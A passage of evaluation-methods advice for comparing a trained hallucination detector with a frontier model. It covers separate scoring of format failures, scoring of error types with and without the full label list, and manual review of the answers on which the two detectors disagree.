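6. **Separate scores for format.** Invalid JSON or a misquoted span is a real fault in a working system, but often an easy one to fix. The team reports how many outputs failed and scores the rest both with and without simple repairs.
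7. **Separate scores for verdicts, positions and types.** The team scores types twice, once with the full list and once with only contradictions and unsupported additions. If the trained detector's lead shrinks sharply the second time, it was mostly following labelling conventions.

The last step is to read the answers on which the two detectors disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 out of 1,000 answers, and the trained detector is right on 35 and the frontier model on 25. The trained detector is one percentage point more accurate, but a split of 35 to 25 could easily be due to chance. Reading those 60 answers takes an afternoon and shows what kind of mistake each detector makes.
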